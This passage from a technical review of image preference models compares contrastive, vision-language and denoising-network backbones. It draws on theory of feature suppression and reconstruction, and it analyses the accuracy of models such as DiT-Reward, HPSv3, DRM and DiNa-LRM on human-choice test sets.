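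Earlier layers may hold more information than the final vector. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) note in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that in SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses images without captions, the features before the last small network are much better than its output. But CLIP's InfoNCE loss does not reward keeping details that captions omit. If CLIP retains finger count, it does so as a by-product of encoding shapes for other purposes, and only a probe can establish whether it does.

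### Feature suppression

An encoder can discard a detail that would help lower the loss if an easier detail already lowers it enough. Chen and colleagues call this feature suppression. They studied it with SimCLR, which trains an encoder to match two randomly altered versions of the same picture and to tell them apart from versions of other pictures.

One experiment used images of two handwritten digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 × 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. A linear classifier, fitted to the frozen features after training, measured how well they identified each digit.

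| Size of the other digit | Small digit, SimCLR | Small digit, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3% | 99.0% |

An untrained network reached 16.5% accuracy, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other was large. Resolution wasn't the cause, because the small digit always had the same number of pixels. The number of objects wasn't the cause either, since SimCLR did well with eight digits of equal size. Lowering the temperature (the inverse of the scale factor τ) reduced the effect, but accuracy was still only 39.9% at the largest size. Hands and signs often take up a small part of a picture with a much larger subject, so preference models could plausibly have the same problem.

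Chen and colleagues also added channels of random bits to the pictures and kept the bits the same in both versions of each picture. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the pictures. A VAE of the same size was much less affected, because it has to rebuild the picture as well as the bits.

The contrastive task requires only enough information to find the right match in the batch. CLIP's batch has 32,768 (2¹⁵) captions, so about 15 bits can be enough in principle, and the batch size must double for training to enforce each further bit. For the prompt "three children holding a sign that says OPEN", the children and the sign already rule out nearly every other caption in a random batch, so the order of the letters, and perhaps even the number of children, adds little.

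Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that optimizing the contrastive loss better does not necessarily stop an encoder from discarding features. They assume that each image is generated from several independent features and that the number of non-matching examples is unlimited. Under these assumptions, for any one feature, there is an encoder that keeps it and another that discards it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. Which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the architecture and which features are easy to learn.

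Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 encoders on synthetic pictures that varied in color, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at identifying color but worse at shape and texture. Making the non-matching examples harder to distinguish improved shape and texture but made color worse. They explain this with a second proof. If all the pictures in a comparison share a feature, that feature cannot help tell them apart, and the encoder that minimizes the loss discards it.

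Preference training resembles this harder setting. PickScore compares two images made from the same prompt, so the general subject seldom determines which one people prefer, and the loss must depend on other differences. By analogy with the proof, fine-tuning on such pairs could strengthen quality features that CLIP's pretraining left weak, possibly while weakening content features. Nobody has proved this for PickScore, whose training also starts from features CLIP has learned.

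Both sets of experiments paired pictures with other pictures, not with captions. In the SimCLR experiments, both versions of a picture contained both digits, so the small digit could have helped match them. A finger count that captions omit doesn't help with matching, so there is even less reason to expect CLIP to record it. Suppression is more relevant to spelling and object counts, which captions do mention. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes several attempts to fix InfoNCE for combinations of images and text, including an added loss term that solves synthetic tasks on which pairwise CLIP training fails. This is evidence that the problem extends beyond SimCLR, but not that it affects fingers or letters.

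### Squared error and low-variance details

An autoencoder trains without captions, so they don't limit what it records, but the size of its encoding does. Suppose two independent numbers describe each picture: its brightness, with a variance of 100, and the severity of a hand defect, with a variance of 1. A linear autoencoder can pass only one number to its decoder, and training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction.

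The best choice is to pass on the brightness, which keeps 100/101, or 99%, of the total variance. Passing on the defect instead would keep 1%. A preference model that receives only the code can then compare two pictures only by brightness, which is unrelated to the defect. If people always prefer the picture with the less malformed hand, the model's accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, even though the reconstruction is nearly perfect.

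If the code could hold two numbers, the autoencoder would keep both, and a linear probe could read the defect perfectly. The defect is therefore lost because the autoencoder is trained on squared error and its code is too small.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how far real pictures behave like this. They calculated the principal components of the pixels, which are independent patterns of variation ordered by how much variance each explains. The best linear autoencoder keeps the top components. Balestriero and LeCun then filtered TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, to keep only the top or bottom components, and trained a classifier on the filtered pictures. It identified the object in 45% of test pictures with the top components, which explain 90% of the variance, and in 55% with the bottom components,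 which explain only 20%.

The mismatch depended on the data. For pictures without a background, such as isolated digits, reconstruction and classification needed much the same components, and a code with 20% of the original dimensions worked well for both. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer categories all increased the mismatch. Generated pictures usually have detailed backgrounds and high resolution, so the mismatch is probably larger for them. But predicting preferences differs from classifying objects, because lighting and overall color, which vary a lot, can affect which picture people like.

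Balestriero and LeCun also found that their autoencoders, including nonlinear ones, learned the top components first and the bottom ones far more slowly. The variance of natural images falls exponentially from one component to the next, and the speed of learning falls with it. They use this to explain why masked autoencoders (MAEs) keep improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. They also cite ImageNet accuracy of about 70% for frozen MAEs and about 84% for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning can therefore reach much of the useful information, which matters because DRM and DiT-Reward fine-tune their backbones.

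### Masking and additive noise

Corrupting the input changes what an autoencoder has to learn, but the type of corruption matters. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder has no effect on how useful its features are for any later task. In the simple case, the autoencoder ranks each component by

λ² / (λ + s)

where λ is the component's variance and s is the variance of the noise. In the two-feature example with s = 10, brightness gets 90.9 and the defect 0.09. The formula rises with λ whatever the value of s, so the order never changes and a one-number code always keeps brightness.

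Masking can change the order. Balestriero and LeCun report that it raised the ImageNet accuracy of MAEs from about 50% to 74%. In their linear analysis, however, the gain depended on the dataset and on the size and share of the hidden patches. For Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification were already well aligned, masking anything larger than single pixels made the features worse.

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give a clearer account of why masking helps. In their model, all coordinates of the data share one hidden feature, and each coordinate also has independent noise, with more noise in some coordinates than in others. For a linear autoencoder that keeps a single direction r, the loss rewards

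without masking: rᵀ Σ r

with masking: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ (Σ − diag Σ) r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data and ρ is the share of hidden coordinates. The diagonal of Σ contains each coordinate's own variance. Masking removes it because a hidden coordinate cannot help to predict itself. Only its correlations with visible coordinates count. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that the masked autoencoder recovers part of the shared feature once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of coordinates. Under certain conditions on the noise, the unmasked one fails at every such multiple.

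Masking does little to preserve the hand defect in the example. Brightness usually affects a whole picture, so encoding it from the visible patches still helps an MAE predict the hidden ones. A sixth finger may occupy only one or two patches and provide no information about the rest of the picture. An MAE has to learn what hands normally look like to fill in a hidden one, but its loss does little to encourage encoding that a visible hand is abnormal. Masking should therefore help most with structure that extends over many patches, such as the pose of a body.

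### Predicting features instead of pixels

Self-distilled encoders such as DINOv2 predict features instead of reconstructing pixels. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a linear model where some features matter and the rest are irrelevant noise. Its term "joint embedding" covers both self-distilled encoders and image-only contrastive ones. Joint embedding and reconstruction both use augmentations, which are random alterations of the training pictures. The paper compares how strongly the augmentations must vary the irrelevant features before each kind of encoder drops them. More data removes this requirement for a model trained with labels, but not for either of these approaches.

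Reconstruction relies less on the augmentations than joint embedding does when the irrelevant features have low variance, and more when they have high variance. If only one feature matters, the formulas simplify so that the threshold between low and high variance is the variance of that feature.

The two-feature example favors joint embedding because brightness has 100 times the variance of the defect. Suppose the augmentations change only the brightness. With unlimited data, the reconstruction model keeps the defect only if these changes have more than 99 times the natural variance of brightness. For joint embedding, any change in brightness is enough, since the defect is then the only feature that stays the same across versions. But if the augmentations also disturb the defect, for example with a variance of 4, joint embedding keeps it only if the brightness changes have more than 4 times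 the natural variance of brightness. Cropping in DINOv2's training can disturb an attribute in this way, since a crop that leaves out a hand cannot help predict its finger count. Joint embedding's advantage therefore depends on augmentations that leave the relevant attribute intact.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested trained networks on photographs with added noise, blur or pixelation. As the corruption went from mild to severe, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell by an average of 25.1% for an MAE, 10.5% for DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and 12.4% for BYOL, another joint-embedding method. Joint embedding is therefore the better choice for recognizing objects in poor photographs. But people usually dislike noise and blur, and an encoder whose features barely respond to them would be a poor basis for predicting that dislike. The test did not measure whether the features recorded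 the corruption itself, so the MAE's larger drop is at most a hint that its features did.

Feature prediction is also sensitive to which regions are hidden. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies JEPA, a method that predicts the features of hidden regions from visible ones. JEPA reached 64.3% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories with large blocks hidden and 40.8% with scattered patches hidden. Across mask types, accuracy varied by 25 points when the network predicted features and by only 7 when it predicted pixels. A comparison between an MAE and a feature-predicting encoder may therefore depend as much on the masks as on the prediction target.

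### Denoising at many noise levels

The proof that Gaussian noise does not help applies to a linear autoencoder with a small code, one noise level and no prompt. The denoising networks behind DRM and DiT-Reward meet none of these conditions, so the proof does not apply to them, even though diffusion models also train on Gaussian noise.

Backbones such as DiT-Reward's have no comparably small code. For a 512 × 512 picture, a single layer of DiT-Reward's backbone produces about 2.5 million numbers, far more than the latent contains, so the network does not have to discard information about the defect to keep information about brightness. The proof is more relevant to the VAE, which does compress the picture, although its training does not rely on pixel error alone.

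Training at many noise levels also gives weak features more influence. With the noisy latent zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε, the flow-matching loss is

‖ (ε − z) − f(zₜ, t, prompt) ‖²

where f is the network's prediction. Since ε − z equals (zₜ − z)/t, an error of size e in the implied estimate of the clean latent costs e²/t². An error at t = 0.1 costs 25 times as much as one of the same size at t = 0.5.

Each feature also has a range of noise levels at which neither copying the input nor guessing the average restores it well. With little noise, copying is nearly enough, and with a lot of noise, the network can do little better than guess the average. For a feature with variance λ, the signal and the noise are equally strong when (1 − t)√λ = t. If brightness and the defect were independent Gaussian features of the latent, this would happen at t = 0.91 for brightness and t = 0.5 for the defect. When signal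 and noise are equally strong, the best estimate has half the squared error of either copying or guessing. Training over the whole range therefore includes levels at which the network gains from encoding the defect, whereas a plain autoencoder that can store only one number never does.

No theorem covers real hands, which are more complicated than Gaussian features. A network can restore a noisy hand better if it has learned that hands have five fingers, so at high noise its features may describe a typical hand instead of the one in the picture. At very low noise, such as the 0.5% that DiT-Reward adds, the network can almost minimize the loss by copying its input, so the loss does little to encourage features that mark a hand as abnormal. The features could still represent the abnormality, because the network uses the same weights at all noise levels.

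The role of the prompt also separates denoising from contrastive training. By Bayes's rule,

log p(image | text) = log( p(text | image) / p(text) ) + log p(image)

The first term on the right is CLIP's ideal similarity. The second, log p(image), measures how plausible the picture is regardless of any caption, and CLIP's objective leaves it out. A generator that learns the distribution of pictures for a prompt has to learn both. If six-fingered hands are rare in its training pictures, log p(image) should be lower for them, even if no caption mentions fingers. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a denoising network to help with anatomy. The benefit isn't guaranteed, because preference models use the network's features rather than this probability, and a plausible picture can still be dull or badly composed.

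### From generating well to judging well

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim for DRM, arguing that a model capable of high-fidelity generation "must possess a profound understanding" of aesthetics, composition and visual harmony. They say CLIP-style training, by contrast, favors what a picture contains over how it presents it. This contrast is too broad, because web captions also mention styles, artists and blur, and an encoder at the contrastive optimum preserves whatever captions mention.

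The claim about generators does not follow either. A generator needs to produce typical hands from noise, while a preference model needs features that differ between normal and malformed hands in a finished picture, in a form that its head can use. A network could have the first ability without the second, especially if its training included few malformed hands. The premise can also fail for a particular attribute, since a generator that renders lighting well may still often misspell signs.

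Balestriero and LeCun found that the quality of an autoencoder's output did not determine how useful its features were. They trained pairs of networks on ten ImageNet categories, one to reconstruct pictures and the other to reconstruct and classify them. Networks with the same reconstruction error, on both training and test pictures, ranged from 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. Denoising networks may behave differently, but Zhang and colleagues would need evidence for that beyond the quality of the generated pictures.

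The main evidence is a comparison between the pretrained network and one of the same design that started from random weights. At 256 × 256 pixels and after one pass through the data, the pretrained network predicted 71.9% of choices correctly on HPDv3, and the randomly initialized one 59.3%. Two more passes raised the latter only to 63.0%. Pretraining as a generator clearly helps, but the experiment did not test pretraining on captions, masked patches or object labels, which might help as much.

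DRM's accuracy on HPDv3 fell only from 74.0% on clean pictures to 73.0% at timestep 500, where noise has already obscured much of the fine detail. Most of the choices it predicts correctly therefore seem to depend on coarse properties such as composition and color. This fits the claim about composition but gives little support for extending that claim to letters or fingers.

The claim can be tested if "understanding" means that a small probe can read an attribute from the frozen features. One test would take a generator that reliably draws five-fingered hands and give its network finished pictures of normal and malformed hands whose difference survives the VAE. If probes can't distinguish the two at any layer or noise level, but a probe on another encoder can with the same pictures at the same resolution, then generating hands well does not ensure features that are useful for judging them.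 A weaker claim is that generation is a better source of such features than caption matching. That would be false if a contrastive backbone of similar size did equally well after the same preference training.

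## Accuracy of trained preference models on the same human choices

Researchers usually compare backbones by training a preference model on each one and measuring pairwise accuracy on the same human choices. By this measure, DiT-Reward, the best denoising model, is nearly tied with HPSv3, one of the strongest vision-language models. When both are trained on the same mixture of data, DiT-Reward leads by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on four test sets. Changing the training data, noise levels or image size while keeping the same backbone often shifts accuracy by more than that.

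### The five test sets

For the ImageReward test set, hired annotators compared pictures made only with Stable Diffusion. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts and judged the resulting pictures, which came from four generators. The Pick-a-Pic validation split has 500 different prompts, according to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced LRM.

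HPDv2's test set has 400 groups of pictures. Each group contains nine pictures that different generators made from the same prompt, and 100 groups also include a real photograph. A group of nine gives 36 pairs and a group of ten gives 45, for a total of 300 × 36 + 100 × 45 = 15,300 pairs. Ten people ranked each group, which gives the 153,000 comparisons Wu and colleagues report. Five of the nine generators do not appear in the training data, so the test also measures how well a model judges unfamiliar pictures. But four of those five came last when Wu and colleagues ranked 20 generators with HPSv2, so many pairs are probably easy.

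Wu and colleagues also compared single annotators with the average ranking and found 85.0% agreement. A model that reproduced the average ranking exactly would therefore match individual annotators about 85% of the time. A model that reaches 85% accuracy against individual choices on HPDv2 has almost no room to improve.

HPDv3 covers newer generators and pairs generated pictures with real ones. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced the dataset and the preference model, reports an average "convergence" among annotators of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement between two individuals on HPDv2, so convergence must be a different measure or cover different pairs. The higher convergence suggests that HPDv3's labels are more consistent, but it does not show the maximum accuracy a model could reach on them.

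GenAI-Bench comes from GenAI Arena, an open platform for evaluating generative models. Neither HPSv3 nor DiNa-LRM was trained on GenAI-Bench, so it tests both on choices from a source outside their training data.

### Accuracy by backbone family

The table below gives accuracies in percent. The GenAI-Bench column and the rows for UnifiedReward, LRM and DiNa-LRM come from Liu and colleagues. The figures for DRM and the smaller HPSv3 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues. UnifiedReward starts from LLaVA-OneVision, another vision-language model.

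| Family | Preference model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP or BLIP | CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | – |
| | ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| | PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| | HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| | MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Vision-language model | UnifiedReward | 63.8 | – | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
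| | HPSv3, 2 billion parameters | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 | – |
| | HPSv3, 7 billion parameters | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Denoising network | LRM, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 59.2 | – | 72.4 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| | LRM, SDXL | 60.4 | – | 71.2 | 53.8 | 61.6 |
| | DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 61.8 | – | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 |
| | DRM | 64.1 | 73.4* | 82.2 | 74.0 | – |
| | DiT-Reward | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 | – |

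\* The same source lists the larger HPSv3 at 72.8 on Pick-a-Pic, not 65.1.

The newer models have a large lead only on HPDv3, where DiT-Reward is 12 points ahead of PickScore, the best of the CLIP models. DiT-Reward trails MPS by half a point on the ImageReward test and PickScore by nearly four points on Pick-a-Pic. These results largely follow the training data. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 were trained on HPDv3, which did not exist when the CLIP and BLIP models came out, while PickScore was trained only on Pick-a-Pic.

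HPSv2 had a further advantage on HPDv2 because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that gave it the highest accuracy on the HPDv2 test set. Its 83.3% accuracy there probably overstates how well it would do on new pairs of the same kind.

CLIP without preference training scores only how well a picture matches its prompt. It picks the image people preferred in 65.1% of HPDv2 pairs but in only 48.6% of HPDv3 pairs, which is no better than guessing. The accuracies alone do not show whether prompt match decides few of the HPDv3 choices or CLIP cannot detect the mistakes that newer generators make in following a prompt.

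### DiT-Reward against HPSv3

The comparison by Yang and colleagues is the closest to a controlled one because both models were trained on the same data mixture. DiT-Reward is more accurate by 0.2 to 1.6 points, with 67.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward, 66.7% against 65.1% on Pick-a-Pic, 85.6% against 85.4% on HPDv2, and 77.6% against 76.9% on HPDv3.

Whether such a lead could be due to chance depends on the number of test pairs and on how often exactly one of the two models is right. Pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If n is the number of independent pairs and d is the share on which exactly one model is right, the lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level when it exceeds roughly

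1.96 √(d / n)

Yang and colleagues do not report d. On HPDv2, d would be about 25% if the two models made their errors independently, and close to zero if they made nearly the same errors. If d were 15%, the threshold for 15,300 pairs would be 0.6 points, three times DiT-Reward's lead. The lead would exceed the threshold only if d were below 1.6%, which is unlikely for two models with such different backbones.

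The true threshold is probably higher, because the pairs are not independent. Each picture in a group of nine appears in eight pairs, so a model that misjudges one picture can get several pairs wrong. Having ten annotators makes the labels more reliable but does not add pictures.

The same value of d gives a rough idea of the other three thresholds:

- **ImageReward:** A lead of 0.2 points would need about 144,000 test pairs to be significant, more than the 136,892 in the entire dataset.
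- **Pick-a-Pic:** With one pair for each of 500 prompts, the threshold would be 3.4 points, about twice the lead of 1.6.
- **HPDv3:** A lead of 0.7 points would need about 11,800 independent pairs.

The HPDv3 lead could therefore be real if the test set is large enough, but the other three leads are probably within sampling error. DiT-Reward leads on all four sets, but if two models were equally good and the tests were independent, one of them would still win all four about one time in eight.

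This calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, which can change accuracy even on a very large test set. Yang and colleagues give one result per model. They also tracked DiT-Reward's accuracy on three of the four test sets during training. If they used those results to decide when to stop training, the comparison slightly favors DiT-Reward.

Many other gaps in the table are too large to be due to chance. DiT-Reward's 12-point lead over PickScore on HPDv3 would be significant with only 200 independent pairs, however often the two models disagreed. Its 2.1-point lead over MPS on HPDv2 is also well above the 0.6-point threshold. However, these differences between the trained models may not come from their backbones.

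### DiNa-LRM and LRM

DiNa-LRM is less accurate than HPSv3 in tests by Liu and colleagues. Its average accuracy over ImageReward, HPDv2, HPDv3 and GenAI-Bench is 71.5% with one noise level and 72.5% with three, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3. With three noise levels, more than half of the gap comes from ImageReward, where HPSv3 leads by 5.3 points, compared with about one to two points on each of the other sets.

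HPSv3's training mixture includes samples from ImageReward, whereas Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM only on HPDv3, which may explain the large gap on ImageReward. Part of the overall gap also comes from how many of the generator's layers DiNa-LRM uses. With one noise level, its average accuracy rose from 68.1% with 8 layers to 71.5% with 12 and 72.8% with 20. Liu and colleagues used 12 in most experiments because computing resources were limited.

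The two LRM models average only about 62% on the same four sets and are close to chance on HPDv3. They do much better on Pick-a-Pic, which supplied their training pairs. In a test on that dataset by LRM's developers, the SDXL version scored 69.3% and the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version 67.2% with a little noise added to the latents, compared with 71.9% for PickScore and 64.8% for HPSv2. Without the added noise, both LRM models were nearly two points less accurate.

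Liu and colleagues then trained a DiNa-LRM on SDXL, which allows a comparison with LRM on the same generator. DiNa-LRM's average accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 61.7% for LRM. Its accuracy was much higher on HPDv3 (74.9% compared with 53.8%) but only slightly higher on ImageReward (60.9% compared with 60.4%). The ten-point average gain must come from the training data, the loss, the head or the choice of layers. The SDXL version was also as accurate as the DiNa-LRM built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator.

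### Pretraining and resolution

Zhang and colleagues also trained DRM from random weights. After three passes through the data, this version was still less accurate on all four test sets than the pretrained version was after one. The gap was 8.9 points on HPDv3 (63.0% against 71.9%), 9.2 on ImageReward, 13.1 on Pick-a-Pic and 10.0 on HPDv2. The third pass added only 0.7 points on HPDv3, so further passes would probably have added little there.

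Pretraining as a generator therefore gives the network something that preference data of this size cannot replace. But the same experiment weakens the case against CLIP backbones. The version with a randomly initialized denoising network came within three points of PickScore and HPSv2 on HPDv3 and beat ImageReward by more than four, even though those models' backbones had been pretrained on very large collections of captioned images. Its advantage was that it had trained on HPDv3. The low accuracy of the CLIP and BLIP models on that test is therefore poor evidence about what their backbones can represent.

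A fairer test would fine-tune a CLIP backbone on DRM's 1.4 million pairs and compare it with DRM at the same resolution. If the CLIP model came close to 74% on HPDv3, most of the apparent advantage of denoising networks over CLIP would be due to newer training data.

Resolution has a smaller effect. Raising the picture size from 256 × 256 to 512 × 512 pixels improved DRM's accuracy by 1.2 points on ImageReward, 1.3 on Pick-a-Pic, and 2.1 on both HPDv2 and HPDv3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DRM can use the finer detail in larger pictures. The improvement may also occur because Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally generates pictures much larger than 256 × 256, so its features may suit larger inputs better.

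In either case, a lead of one or two points over HPSv2 could come from input size alone, since HPSv2 takes smaller pictures. The gain is also not evidence that DRM became better at judging small text or hands, because sharper pictures can help with texture and lighting too.

### Model size

DiT-Reward improved with a larger generator. Yang and colleagues trained it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) and Large (8.1 billion), using the same data, loss and evaluation. The larger version scored 9.1 points higher on ImageReward, 5.8 on Pick-a-Pic, 5.9 on HPDv2 and 6.1 on HPDv3.

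Liu and colleagues found no such growth when they trained DiNa-LRM on different generators. Average accuracy was 71.6% with SDXL and 71.5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It was lower with the larger generators, at 70.2% with Z-Image-Turbo (which they list at 7 billion parameters) and 69.9% with FLUX.1-dev (12 billion). They used only the first 16 layers of Z-Image-Turbo and the first 19 of FLUX.1-dev, and did not search for a better choice of layers. They suggest that larger generators spread the useful information over more or deeper layers, and that the preference data may limit accuracy more than the generator does.

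The two results are easier to reconcile if Yang and colleagues' method suited the Medium version poorly. Other groups got higher accuracy from the same generator. DRM reached 64.1% on ImageReward, and DiNa-LRM reached 84.3% on HPDv2 and 75.0% on HPDv3. DiT-Reward on the Large version scores only 2.9, 1.3 and 2.6 points higher, respectively. These models were also trained on different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the generator's size explains only part of the improvement Yang and colleagues found.

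The accuracy of vision-language models also depends on their size. Zhang and colleagues report that the larger HPSv3 beats the smaller one by 8.9 points on ImageReward, 4.6 on HPDv2 and 10.6 on HPDv3. These gaps are much greater than those between DiT-Reward and the larger HPSv3, so comparisons between families require models of similar size.

DRM was an attempt at such a comparison. With about 2 billion parameters, it beats the 2-billion-parameter HPSv3 by 6.2 points on ImageReward, 1.4 on HPDv2 and 7.7 on HPDv3. This is the strongest accuracy evidence for denoising backbones, at least among small models. However, DRM's parameter count covers only the denoising network. The text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 add roughly 5 billion parameters, whereas HPSv3's count includes the language model that processes the prompt. Part of DRM's lead could therefore come from a stronger representation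 of the prompt. The two models' heads and training mixtures also differ somewhat.

### How the choice of pairs affects a score

When LRM was trained on all of Pick-a-Pic, without filtering, its score differences had a correlation of 0.13 with those of the aesthetic predictor and 0.23 with those of CLIP. With the strictest filter, the correlation with the aesthetic predictor rose to 0.49 and the correlation with CLIP fell to 0.10, so filtering made the score depend more on aesthetics and less on the prompt.

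The weaker link with CLIP is surprising because the filter also removed every pair in which the winner had the lower CLIP score. The developers' explanation is that a diffusion model, unlike CLIP, is not explicitly trained to match pictures with text, and so overfits to how a picture looks. Such overfitting would be a weakness of the backbone.

But the filter could also explain the result. In the filtered pairs, the winner was never worse on the aesthetic predictor, so a model could predict most labels from appearance while learning little about the prompt. A model with a CLIP backbone might have done the same. To separate the two explanations, the developers would have had to train a CLIP model on the same 101,573 pairs.

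The SDXL version of LRM, trained with the less strict filter that the developers finally chose, had a correlation of 0.39 with VQAScore, the same as the average for ImageReward, PickScore and two versions of HPSv2. A denoising network can therefore learn to follow this measure of prompt match as closely as CLIP and BLIP models do. The comparison somewhat favors LRM, because the developers had used VQAScore to select its training pairs.

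### Why accuracy does not isolate the backbone

Preference models with the same backbone can differ considerably in accuracy, which suggests that accuracy doesn't depend mainly on the backbone. DRM, DiNa-LRM and the smaller DiT-Reward all start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but they score 64.1%, 61.8% and 57.9% on the ImageReward test. That 6.2-point range is about 30 times DiT-Reward's lead over HPSv3 on the same test. The three models also differ by 4.6 points on HPDv2 and 3.4 on HPDv3.

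Vision-language models vary in the same way. UnifiedReward-Think has the same backbone as UnifiedReward but writes out its reasoning before scoring. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it was 5.3 points less accurate than UnifiedReward on ImageReward and 5.9 points less on HPDv3.

The noise levels used in training can matter even more. When Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM only on clean latents, it reached 59.2% on HPDv2. Training across all noise levels, with the same data and the same fixed variance in the loss, raised this to 78.7%. On HPDv3, the source of the training pairs, the difference was only 0.7 points. Testing only the clean-latent version on HPDv2 could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the backbone cannot represent what people prefer in those images.

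DiT-Reward also trains on nearly clean latents, but it reaches 85.6% on HPDv2. One likely reason is that its training mixture includes HPDv2 pairs as well as HPDv3 pairs.

Published figures for the same model also disagree. Zhang and colleagues list HPSv3 at 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, whereas Yang and colleagues ran the released model with the official protocol and got 65.1%. HPSv3 is 6.1 points ahead of DiT-Reward by the first figure and 1.6 points behind by the second. Neither paper explains the difference. The official protocol gives partial credit for ties, so a different way of handling them may account for some of it. DRM's 73.4% comes from the same table as the 72.8%, so its lead over HPSv3 is probably 0.6 points, not the 8.3 that the 65.1% figure would give.

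The discrepancy on HPDv3 is smaller. Liu and colleagues list HPSv3 at 76.0%, and Yang and colleagues list it at 76.9%. This 0.9-point difference is also larger than DiT-Reward's 0.7-point lead.

DiT-Reward and HPSv3 share a training mixture but differ in size, head and input. Their similar accuracy shows that a preference model with a denoising backbone can be about as accurate as one built on a strong vision-language model, though the two might not be equally accurate if their backbones had the same number of parameters and each had the head that suited it best.

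HPSv3 and DiT-Reward could also make very different errors despite their similar accuracy. HPSv3 gets 23.1% of the HPDv3 pairs wrong and DiT-Reward 22.4%, so they would disagree on 45.5% of the pairs if none of their errors overlapped. For example, one could be better at judging anatomy and the other at checking whether an image matches the prompt. To find out, researchers would need to publish each model's choice on every pair and label the pairs in which a misspelled sign, a wrong object count or a malformed hand decided the human choice.

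## What frozen encoders already contain, by layer and noise level

Fine-tuning changes a backbone's features, so the accuracy of a fine-tuned preference model does not show how much pretraining contributed. A frozen probe avoids this problem because only its small head learns from the human choices. With one, Yang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large contains a lot of information about preferences before any adaptation. Frozen CLIP features also contain a good deal, but it is unclear which contains more because Yang and colleagues did not train the same head on both.

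### What a probe can detect

A probe can fail because its head is too simple, even when the features contain everything it needs.

Suppose half the prompts in a test ask for an OPEN sign and half for a CLOSED sign, and people always prefer the picture with the right sign. The features include a number a, which is 1 if the picture shows an OPEN sign and −1 if it shows a CLOSED sign, and a number b, which encodes the word in the prompt the same way. The sign is right when ab = 1.

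A linear head computes w₁a + w₂b. Both pictures in a pair have the same prompt, so the term with b cancels. The head therefore always scores the same word higher, whichever word the prompt specifies, and its accuracy is 50%. An MLP with one hidden layer can compute the product ab and rank every pair correctly from the same features.

Fine-tuning can extract more information than a larger head can, because it also changes the earlier layers, where details that later layers mix together may still be intact. The result from a frozen encoder is therefore a lower limit on what that backbone can contribute.

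Random guessing is also too low a baseline for a probe, because simple properties such as brightness predict some human choices. A head can therefore beat 50% with features that required no pretraining. A head trained on overall choices could predict 72% of them using only lighting and composition.

### Frozen image generators

Yang and colleagues froze the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained a head with about 10 million parameters on its averaged image features, using the same training pairs as for the full DiT-Reward. The table compares the result with three others, in percent. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small head on frozen CLIP image features, trained on people's ratings of single images. The figures for the network that started from random weights come from Zhang and colleagues.

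| Model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| DRM, all layers trained from random weights | 53.7 | 59.0 | 70.1 | 63.0 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |

On all four sets, the frozen generator beats the version of DRM trained from random weights, by 9.3 points on HPDv3 and 7.9 on HPDv2. Training on human choices adjusted every layer of that DRM, but only the head of the frozen generator. DRM is a smaller network, and this version took only 256 × 256 pixel images, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Learning to generate images seems to produce features from which a head can predict preferences.

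The frozen Large generator is also about as accurate as a fully adapted DiT-Reward built on the Medium generator. It is 0.8 points better on HPDv3, equal on Pick-a-Pic, 0.4 points worse on ImageReward, and 1.7 points worse on HPDv2.

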